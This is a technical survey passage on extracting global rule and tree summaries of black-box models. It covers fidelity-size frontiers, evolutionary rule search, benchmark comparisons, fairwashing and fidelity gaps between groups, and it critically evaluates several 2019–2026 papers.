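Larger trees are less likely to leave such gaps, because the class also includes worse versions of every good tree. Suppose one tree matches the model on 30 more samples than an equally explainable candidate, and changing the output at one of that tree's leaves would lose 25 matches. The changed tree is still five samples ahead of the candidate, within the ten-sample window, so the candidate fails the check. A candidate can pass only if, for every tree that dominates it, all the versions changed in this way fall outside the window.

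The explainability limit makes no difference on three of the four problems that Joshi and colleagues discuss in most detail. With equal weights and at most five nodes, every tree on those three problems scores between 15 and 19, so a window of 5 points includes every tree more explainable than the candidate. On these problems, a verified tree can be dominated only by trees that match the model on over ten more samples than it does.

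### Results on four problems

Joshi and colleagues compared their method with the exact tool from Torfah and colleagues, restricted to trees. Both had 20 minutes per problem, and the new method spent half of that on each phase.

| Problem | Input variables | Exact tool | Search and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 3 | Whole frontier | See below |
| Balance Scale | 4 | Whole frontier | See below |
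| Car Evaluation | 6 | No trees | At least 4 trees, 2 verified |
| Yeast | 8 | No trees | At least 4 trees, 2 verified |

The frontiers for the runway and Balance Scale together have 12 points, and the tree search found eight of them before any checking. On the runway, all of its trees were Pareto-optimal except tree P, which fell short of the frontier by about one sample, well within the sampling error. With a five-minute limit, the exact tool still handled the runway but found only one point for Balance Scale. The new method verified fewer trees than before but still returned some.

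These results are encouraging, but the comparison with the true frontier covers only the two smallest problems, where the approximation is least needed. Finding eight of 12 points with three or four variables doesn't show what share the search would find with eight variables. For Car Evaluation and Yeast, the true frontier is unknown, and the check rules out only small improvements.

The black-box models were also small. For Balance Scale, Car Evaluation and Yeast, Joshi and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of seven neurons each, which have only a few hundred parameters. These problems are larger only in the number of variables available to the tree. The method uses only a network's outputs, so a larger network wouldn't slow it down directly. But a larger network could compute a more complicated function, which a five-node tree might summarise badly.

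Yeast is also probably small enough for other exact methods. Each of its eight variables has three branches, so trees with at most five nodes can produce only 21,067 different regions between them. Matches with the model and explainability points both add up across branches, so dynamic programming would work here and should take an ordinary computer only minutes. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (2023) describes a version that returns a whole frontier. The exact tool probably failed on Yeast because its general-purpose solver doesn't exploit this additive structure.

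The method of Joshi and colleagues has a clearer advantage when a tree's explainability score isn't the sum of its branches' scores. The number of distinct variables is one such score, since two branches may use the same variable. Their method can use any explainability score that can be encoded for a SAT solver.

### Evolving a population of rule sets

Evolutionary algorithms have no checking phase, so they can work with larger and more flexible classes of summary. The most widely used one for two or more objectives is NSGA-II, which Deb and colleagues published in 2002. It maintains a population of candidates, makes new ones by combining and altering them, and then selects which to keep.

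The algorithm first sorts the candidates by domination. The undominated ones form the first front. It sets these aside, and the remaining candidates that are now undominated form the second front, and so on. It fills the next generation front by front, starting with the first. Among the runway diagrams from the last section, A, B, C and the invented D form the first front, and F, which C dominates, is in the second.

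If a front doesn't fit completely, NSGA-II prefers candidates with few close neighbours. Suppose there is room for only three of A, B, C and D. NSGA-II keeps the two ends, A and B. To choose between C and D, it takes the gap between each candidate's two neighbours on each score, divides it by the range of that score, and adds the two results. It keeps the candidate with the larger total.

```
C: (0.94 − 0.70)/0.33 + (0.925 − 0.71)/0.24 = 1.62
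D: (0.90 − 0.61)/0.33 + (0.95 − 0.89)/0.24  = 1.13
```

C has more space around it than D, so C is kept and D is dropped. If there were room for one more, D would be kept too, even though no weighted sum would select it.

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) uses NSGA-II to summarise neural networks that make medical predictions. Its two objectives are to maximise fidelity to the network and minimise the number of conditions. Each run evolves a population of 100 rule sets for 200 generations. If several rules apply to a patient, each adds a coefficient to the total for its output, and the output with the highest total wins. A condition can also compare two variables or raise one to a power. The condition count reflects neither the coefficients nor the complexity of individual conditions, so ten conditions here may be harder to read than ten in an ordinary rule set.

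The researchers also ran the evolution with fidelity as the only objective. They trained each network on patients whose measurements were all in the middle of the range and kept patients with extreme measurements for a separate test. The table shows average results over ten runs when the middle 80% of the data counted as in range. "One" and "two" refer to the number of objectives.

| Data set | Conditions, one | Conditions, two | Label accuracy in range, one → two | Label accuracy out of range, one → two |
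|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 38.63 | 1.50 | 0.947 → 0.947 | 0.909 → 0.925 |
| Heart disease | 132.38 | 7.00 | 0.900 → 0.893 | 0.829 → 0.848 |
| Diabetes | 102.89 | 5.80 | 0.720 → 0.724 | 0.700 → 0.698 |

On the diabetes dataset, adding the second objective removed about 94% of the conditions and left label accuracy almost unchanged. An objective like this is worth including when evolving rule sets.

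### Does this challenge the trade-off?

Kodavanti and colleagues argue that their results challenge the trade-off between performance and explainability, because the concise rule sets were often more accurate than the long ones. Their tables compare the two both in and out of range on three data sets, each divided in three ways, which gives 18 comparisons. The concise rule sets were more accurate in eight, less accurate in nine and tied in one. Conciseness therefore reduced accuracy very little, but it didn't generally improve it.

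Even a consistent improvement would not refute the trade-off, because it would only show that the long rule sets were far from the frontier. They had probably collected many useless conditions, which the second objective helped the search avoid. Measuring how much extra conditions can raise fidelity would require the best fidelity at each size, but the paper's tables report only the rule set with the highest in-range accuracy from each run.

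A more serious problem is that the paper doesn't report how often the final rule sets agreed with the network on test data. The evolution rewards agreement with the network, but the tables report label accuracy.

On the breast cancer data, we can partly work out how often the rules agreed with the network. In range, the network was right on every test case, so the rules' agreement with it equals their accuracy, 94.7%. Out of range, the network was right on 75.9% of cases and the rules from the single-objective runs on 90.9%. By the limit derived earlier from label accuracies, these rules agreed with the network on at most 85% of those cases. The concise rules were right on 92.5%, which lowers the limit to 83.4%.

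As classifiers, these rule sets did very well. If these results hold up, a hospital predicting breast cancer in patients with unusual measurements should prefer the rules to the network. An average of 1.5 conditions is also easy to check. But these are reasons to replace the network, and they give little evidence of how well the rules explain it.

The same rules explain the network least reliably for patients with extreme measurements, where the network makes the most mistakes. The rules' output differs from the network's for at least 15% of these patients. A doctor who used the rules to understand why the network fails on these patients would be misled, because the rules don't reproduce many of its failures.

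Kodavanti and colleagues also suggest that the network smooths out noise in the labels, so that rules learned from it generalise better than rules learned from the data. They compare NeuroRule with EVOTER, which evolves the same kind of rules directly from the true labels. With accuracy as the only objective, NeuroRule had the higher label accuracy in 15 of the 18 comparisons. With conciseness as a second objective, it was ahead in only eight. Rewarding short rules seems to have provided most of the network's benefit, so someone who has the labels and only wants a good classifier may not need the network.

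In a third experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues assumed that the original data were no longer available, so they evolved the rules from the network's outputs on random inputs drawn within each variable's range. In-range label accuracy was lower than with the original inputs for all nine divisions of the data, falling from 0.899 to 0.824 on one breast cancer division. They suggest that the rules had copied the network's behaviour in regions where it had little training data. That is plausible, but without fidelity scores it is hard to tell whether the new rules imitated the network better or worse. They also used only as many random inputs as there were original examples, although they could have queried the network as often as they liked.

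### Evolving for other objectives

NSGA-II can optimise other pairs of scores too. *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (Fabbretti, Pasquino and colleagues, 2026) summarises a model that predicts whether small Italian companies will go bankrupt. Its method, DEXiRE-EVO, optimises fidelity and how closely the variables in the rules match those a separate explanation method rates as important to the model. Size is not an objective, so the frontier doesn't show how much fidelity a shorter rule set would lose.

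Only about 1.4% of the yearly company records precede a bankruptcy, so Fabbretti and colleagues replace ordinary fidelity with balanced accuracy. They calculate the share of the model's "default" outputs that the rules reproduce, do the same for "no default", and average the two. Rules that never predict a default would score 0.5. DEXiRE-EVO averaged 0.856 over three versions of the data, compared with 0.832 for DEXiRE, an earlier method without the evolutionary search. DEXiRE-EVO also scored higher on the choice of variables (0.684 against 0.444), but this is less surprising because it was the only one of the two optimising that score.

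The resulting rules can still be short. One rule set predicts default for companies between 9 and 40 years old whose retained earnings are below −8% of assets, and for any company at least 9 years old whose cash flow is at most 2% of assets. Its balanced fidelity is 0.853. Adding the number of conditions as a third objective would show whether a shorter rule set could match this fidelity.

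## Comparing methods on outputs, size and reasons

A summary can match a black-box model's outputs while relying on different variables. Fidelity and size don't reveal this, so some comparisons of methods, including *Interpreting Random Forests*, also measure structural similarity, which is how closely a summary's variables and splits match the model's.

### Twelve summaries of a random forest

The researchers applied 12 methods to random forests of 500 trees. They ran 11 simulations 100 times each and tested the methods on 67 public data sets, with ten runs per data set, each holding out a different tenth of the data. Two earlier experiments that they review covered only six data sets and three simulations.

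Nine of the methods fit a readable model to the forest's outputs. They include a single linear model, two ordinary trees (OC-CART and CTree), a tree with a linear model in each leaf (SLIM), and three methods that combine weighted rules (Node Harvest, SIRUS and RuleFit). The remaining three use the trees inside the forest. MRT picks the most typical tree, ART builds a new tree that resembles the existing ones, and inTrees selects rules from the paths through them.

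Besides size and agreement with the forest's outputs, the study scores structural similarity. For each tree in the forest, it calculates the share of variables that either the tree or the summary uses, but not both, and then averages these shares over all the trees. For example, suppose there are five variables and the forest has two trees, one that tests age and income and one that tests age and credit score. A summary that tests only age differs from each tree on one variable in five, so its distance from the forest is 0.2.

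Leaving out a variable that fewer than half the trees use improves a summary's score on this distance. If 40% of the trees test a variable, a summary that uses it differs from the other 60%, while a summary that leaves it out differs from only 40%. The distance also doesn't account for thresholds or the order of tests. In a simulation with only two variables, ten methods got a perfect score because they used both.

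Most methods were limited to about nine splits or conditions, but some summaries were far larger. In the simulations with numerical outputs, ART used only three or four splits, while Node Harvest had a median of 103 components and MRT, which can't shorten the tree it picks, had 671. The MRT figure is surprising because the paper gives the forests a minimum node size of 10% of the training data, which should limit each tree to a few dozen splits at most. Elsewhere the paper describes the forest's trees as unconstrained, so the forests may have been more complicated than the stated settings suggest.

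No method was best on every objective. These were the leaders on the public data sets:

| Objective | Numerical outputs | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Match the forest's outputs | SLIM | inTrees |
| Use the forest's variables | MRT | MRT |
| Stay small | ART | ART and CTree |
| Predict the true outcome | SLIM | inTrees |
| Run quickly | OC-CART | OC-CART |

SLIM came closest to the forest's outputs on 23 of the 28 data sets with numerical outputs. The single linear model beat SLIM on only three, but was among the three best methods on 14. When the two are about equally faithful, the researchers recommend the linear model, because one set of coefficients is easier to understand than a different set in every leaf.

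MRT's lead on structural similarity is less impressive because MRT comes close to optimising that score directly. It chooses the tree with the smallest average distance from the others, and its distance measure uses the same information as the test.

### Should a summary leave out noise variables?

In the simulations, the researchers knew which variables affected the true outcome ("effect variables") and which did not ("noise variables"). One simulation had eight effect variables and 92 noise variables. The table shows the median share of each type that the summaries used.

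| Method | Effect variables used | Noise variables used |
|---|---|---|
| Node Harvest | 87.5% | 0% |
| SIRUS | 75% | 0% |
| RuleFit | 62.5% | 0% |
| Linear model | 100% | 23.9% |
| MRT | 100% | 100% |

The study treats a summary as more reliable if it uses the effect variables and avoids the noise variables. But MRT's tree is taken directly from the forest, so the noise variables in that tree must be ones the forest uses. A summary that leaves them out describes the data better than it describes the forest. Label accuracy and fidelity differ in the same way. Node Harvest's rules would suit a scientist who wants to know what affects the outcome, but they could mislead someone checking whether the forest relies on irrelevant information.

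### When some runs fail

Failed runs can distort the rankings. Node Harvest produced results for only 13 of the 28 data sets with numerical outputs, and was among the three best at matching the forest's outputs on seven of those 13.

| Method | Top three, where it ran | Top three, all 28 data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Node Harvest | 7 of 13 (54%) | 7 of 28 (25%) |
| Linear model | 14 of 28 (50%) | 14 of 28 (50%) |

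Node Harvest looks slightly better than the linear model if the failures don't count, and half as good if they do. Ignoring the failures is unfair because they weren't random. Nine of the 13 data sets that Node Harvest completed were smaller than the median, and ART and RuleFit exceeded the 24-hour limit on the largest data sets, which have over 500,000 rows.

Ranks also improve when a method is missing, because every method it would have beaten moves up one place. A rank can also be based on very little data. On a bike-sharing data set, eight of Node Harvest's ten runs failed, so its rank there is based on the other two.

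Counting a failure as last place makes sense for someone who needs a working tool, but not for someone who wants to know whether the idea behind a method is sound, because the cause may be old software. The Node Harvest package, for example, was withdrawn from the main R software archive in 2022 over unresolved problems. The fairest report would rank methods on the data sets they all completed and give the failure rate separately.

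### Domination between methods

SLIM is usually more faithful and ART gives smaller summaries, so choosing between them involves a trade-off. But in the simulation with 92 noise variables, MRT had the largest summaries and agreed least with the forest's outputs, so every other method dominated it on those two scores. MRT had the best structural similarity, however, so no method dominates it if that is included as a third score.

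*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) has a clearer case of domination. It summarises a model that classifies items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. The model uses the words in each paper and in papers up to two links away. Cavalcante and Rocha compare their method, AXSGC, with an earlier one called LogicXGNN.

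| Data set | AXSGC fidelity | AXSGC rules | LogicXGNN fidelity | LogicXGNN rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (artificial) | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

AXSGC dominates on the three citation networks and LogicXGNN on BAShapes. The results are little help in judging how much fidelity a shorter rule set would lose, because each method ran at only one setting, a tree up to 12 tests deep, which allows thousands of rules. AXSGC's 77 rules for Cora average about eight conditions each, 620 in total, which is too many for most people to read.

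The comparison also favours AXSGC because its rules test whether a word appears in an explanation of the model's output for a paper, rather than in the paper itself. To make this explanation, AXSGC runs the model and then discards words as long as the remaining ones still guarantee the same output.

This gives the rules information about the model's output. Suppose there are two classes, "neuron" favours class A, "gene" favours class B, and a paper contains both words. If the model outputs A, the explanation may include "neuron" but will never include "gene", because a word that counts against the output can't help guarantee it. One word from the explanation then reveals the class. With Cora's seven classes, a word reveals less, but the rules still depend on information available only by running the model. A fidelity of 90.7% therefore doesn't show how well a reader could predict the model's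 output from the papers alone.

The PubMed result needs checking too. The model's label accuracy there is 99.9%, compared with 74.4% on Cora and 61.7% on Citeseer, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### The right outputs for the wrong reasons

When two variables are correlated, a tree that uses one can imitate a model that uses the other. Suppose a bank's model approves everyone who lives in the west of a city and denies everyone in the east. Most people in the west own their homes, and most in the east rent.

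| District | Owns home | Rents |
|---|---|---|
| West (model approves) | 480 | 20 |
| East (model denies) | 30 | 470 |

A tree that approves homeowners and denies tenants matches the model on 950 of these 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 0.95. It has a single test and is easy to read. But the model will still deny a tenant in the east who follows the tree's rule and buys a home.

Queries can expose the mistake if they change one variable while holding the other fixed.

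| Test inputs | Fidelity of the homeowner tree | Fidelity of a district tree |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 applicants | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Home ownership shuffled among applicants | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Home ownership reversed for everyone | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Some of the altered applicants may be unrealistic. That would matter for estimating how often the tree is wrong in ordinary use, but less for finding out which variable the model responds to.

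In this example, an ordinary search would select the district tree if it were allowed to test district. If the correlation were closer, with only one applicant in 500 breaking the pattern, a random sample of 333 would contain no such applicant about half the time. In those samples, the two trees would have the same fidelity and size, so these scores could not be used to choose the right one.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a stricter set of tests. It summarises networks that make predictions from tables of data, and requires four things of a rule:

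- Its scores must correlate with the model's at 0.85 or more.
- Its label accuracy must be within three percentage points of the model's.
- It must agree with the model on individual cases, with a kappa of at least 0.8.
- It must still match after the researchers alter the model so that only the components named in the rule remain.

The last test checks reasons as well as outputs, but it requires access to the model's internals.

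### Misleading summaries and trust

People may trust a model because a faithful summary leaves out the variables they object to. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested this with law students and a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime.

The researchers first asked 47 students which of 37 variables such a model should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous jail terms and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the variables the students most wanted. The model was a readable set of rules, so they could also test whether people trusted it when they saw how it worked.

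Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of three summaries, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary with race, gender and the welcome variables | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary with none of these variables | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary with only the welcome variables | 98.2% | 88% |

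The groups had only about ten people each, so the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 9.1% and 88% less than one time in 500. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared. The instructions had warned them that the summaries showed correlations rather than causes, but this didn't prevent the effect.

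Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove when such a summary must exist. Suppose the best unrestricted summary disagrees with the model on 1% of inputs, the best model without race and gender disagrees with the original on 1.5%, and leaving those variables out of a summary of this second model adds another 0.5% disagreement. Disagreement rates can at most add up, so some summary without race or gender disagrees with the original on no more than 1 + 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 4.5% of inputs. The 1.5% counts twice because the proof goes from the original model to the restricted one and back. Misleading summaries are therefore easy to find when other variables reveal race and gender.

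Lakkaraju and Bastani produced their most misleading summary by banning the unwelcome variables and rewarding the search for using the welcome ones. The preference weights in the runway example provide the same kind of reward, so a user who gives high weights to variables that seem sensible may get a reassuring summary without anyone intending to deceive them.

Letting people question the model may help. In a small follow-up, six other students could explore different summaries, including ones that showed how the model treated each race and gender, and only one of them trusted the model.

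### Fair-looking summaries of unfair models

A company could produce a misleading summary on purpose. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) used a search that favours rule lists with high fidelity, short length and low unfairness. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a favourable output.

They summarised random forests trained on two data sets. For each forest, they picked the most faithful rule list that was at most half as unfair as the forest.

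| Data set | Forest's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (by gender) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| Reoffending (by race) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

The income result is worrying because many people would accept a fidelity of 0.908. The reoffending result is weaker because the rule list fails to reproduce a quarter of the forest's outputs.

A small loss of fidelity can hide a lot of unfairness if the affected group is small. Suppose 300 of a bank's 1,000 applicants are under 30. The bank's model approves 120 of them (40%) and 420 of the other 700 (60%), so its unfairness, measured as the gap between these rates, is 0.20. A summary that matches the model except for approving 30 more of the younger applicants has a fidelity of 0.97, but it raises their approval rate to 50% and halves the apparent gap to 0.10.

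In a follow-up, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested four data sets, four kinds of black-box model and several measures of unfairness. Linear summaries at most half as unfair as the model had a fidelity above 81% on the reoffending data and above 90% on the other three data sets. (On one of those three, which concerns credit-card defaults, the models' unfairness was only about 0.03 to begin with.)

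A summary tailored to one group of complainants generally worked on other people too, although the researchers had expected it to fail. Such summaries could also match models they were not fitted to. One had 95% fidelity to its own neural network and 93% to 95% fidelity to three other models. Checking for a drop in fidelity on new people or an updated model is therefore not a reliable way to catch a manipulated summary.

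The 2021 paper suggests computing the whole range of unfairness among summaries with a given fidelity. If the range is wide, a company can choose a flattering summary. Computing the range is a good use of a frontier because it shows an auditor what the company could have picked. But an auditor who can query the model doesn't need a summary to measure this kind of unfairness, because they can calculate the approval rates directly from the model's outputs.

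### Fidelity can differ between groups

The bank's misleading summary has a fidelity of 0.97 overall, but only 0.90 for applicants under 30. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such differences in summaries that nobody had manipulated. The table gives their results for small trees that summarise neural networks, in percentage points of fidelity.

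| Prediction | Groups | Worst group's shortfall from the average | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 2.3 |

Most of the shortfalls are small, but on the bar-exam data the average fidelity would seriously mislead someone in the worst-served group. The worst-served group wasn't always a minority. Trees restricted to fewer variables sometimes had larger gaps, so making a summary easier to read can make it less faithful for some people in particular.

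Giving every group equal weight in the fitting data didn't reliably close the gaps for trees. Making the neural network fairer reduced the bar-exam gap from 7.4 points to 0.8. But when the researchers made the network's pass rates nearly equal across groups, it predicted a pass for over 99% of students, and a model that nearly always gives the same output is easy to imitate for every group.

Balagopalan and colleagues also connect these gaps with fairwashing. They prove that the difference between the summary's unfairness and the model's equals the difference between the groups' average errors, where a wrong approval counts as +1 and a wrong denial as −1. In the bank example, the average error is 30/300 = 0.10 for younger applicants and 0 for older ones. This difference accounts for the whole fall in unfairness from 0.20 to 0.10.

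If the summary instead wrongly approved 30 younger applicants and wrongly denied another 30, fidelity for that group would be 0.80, but the summary would show the model's unfairness correctly because these errors would cancel out. A useful report therefore gives both the fidelity and the balance of wrong approvals and wrong denials for each group.

### Replacing the model instead

In a 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Balagopalan and colleagues cite one argument for this view, that a summary without perfect fidelity must be wrong about some inputs. If fidelity were perfect on every possible input, the summary could replace the model. An interpretable model also avoids misstated reasons, because the rules people read are the rules that make the decision.

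The model still has to be small enough to read. State and colleagues call decision trees transparent unless they are large. The runway monitor is a decision tree, but it needed a summary because it has more than 800 nodes.

Rudin's advice is for people who can choose the model. An auditor usually can't, and has to describe the model already in use. If the auditor trains a readable tree on the bank's past data, the tree may predict repayments well without using age, even if the bank's model denies loans because of age. In the 2019 paper, Aïvodji and colleagues note that building a transparent model requires the cooperation of whoever trains and uses it, whereas an auditor can try to summarise a black-box model without that cooperation.

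So a bank that could use an equally accurate readable model should do so. Until it does, an auditor has good reason to summarise the model the bank already uses. The fairwashing experiments suggest that the auditor should build the summary and choose the test inputs, rather than accept a summary from the bank.

### How large are the models?

Most of the black-box models in this research are small by current standards. The networks that Joshi and colleagues summarised had a few hundred parameters. The graph classifier for Cora has about 10,000 parameters, one for each pairing of 1,433 words with seven classes. None of the models described so far is a learned control policy, such as a network that steers a robot.

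Language models are much larger. The trees that Ozaki and colleagues extracted from them covered only the choice between "he" and "she" in 360 sentences. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) attempts a broader task, summarising two language models that judge whether text is safe. Judging by their names, the models have about 5 billion and 8 billion parameters. Its rules have the form "this output if concept A is present, despite concepts B and C".

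For one of the judges, the rules' fidelity ranged from 0.71 to 0.98 across seven data sets, compared with 0.22 to 0.71 for an earlier method. These figures are encouraging for models of this size. However, the paper's main results table gives fidelity and loss of performance but not the number of rules, so readers can't tell from it how much they would have to read to get that fidelity.

Counting the rules would also leave out how hard each one is to apply. Anyone can compare a loan applicant's age with 30, but deciding whether a text contains a concept such as "threat" takes judgment, so two readers could apply the same short rule to the same text and get different outputs.
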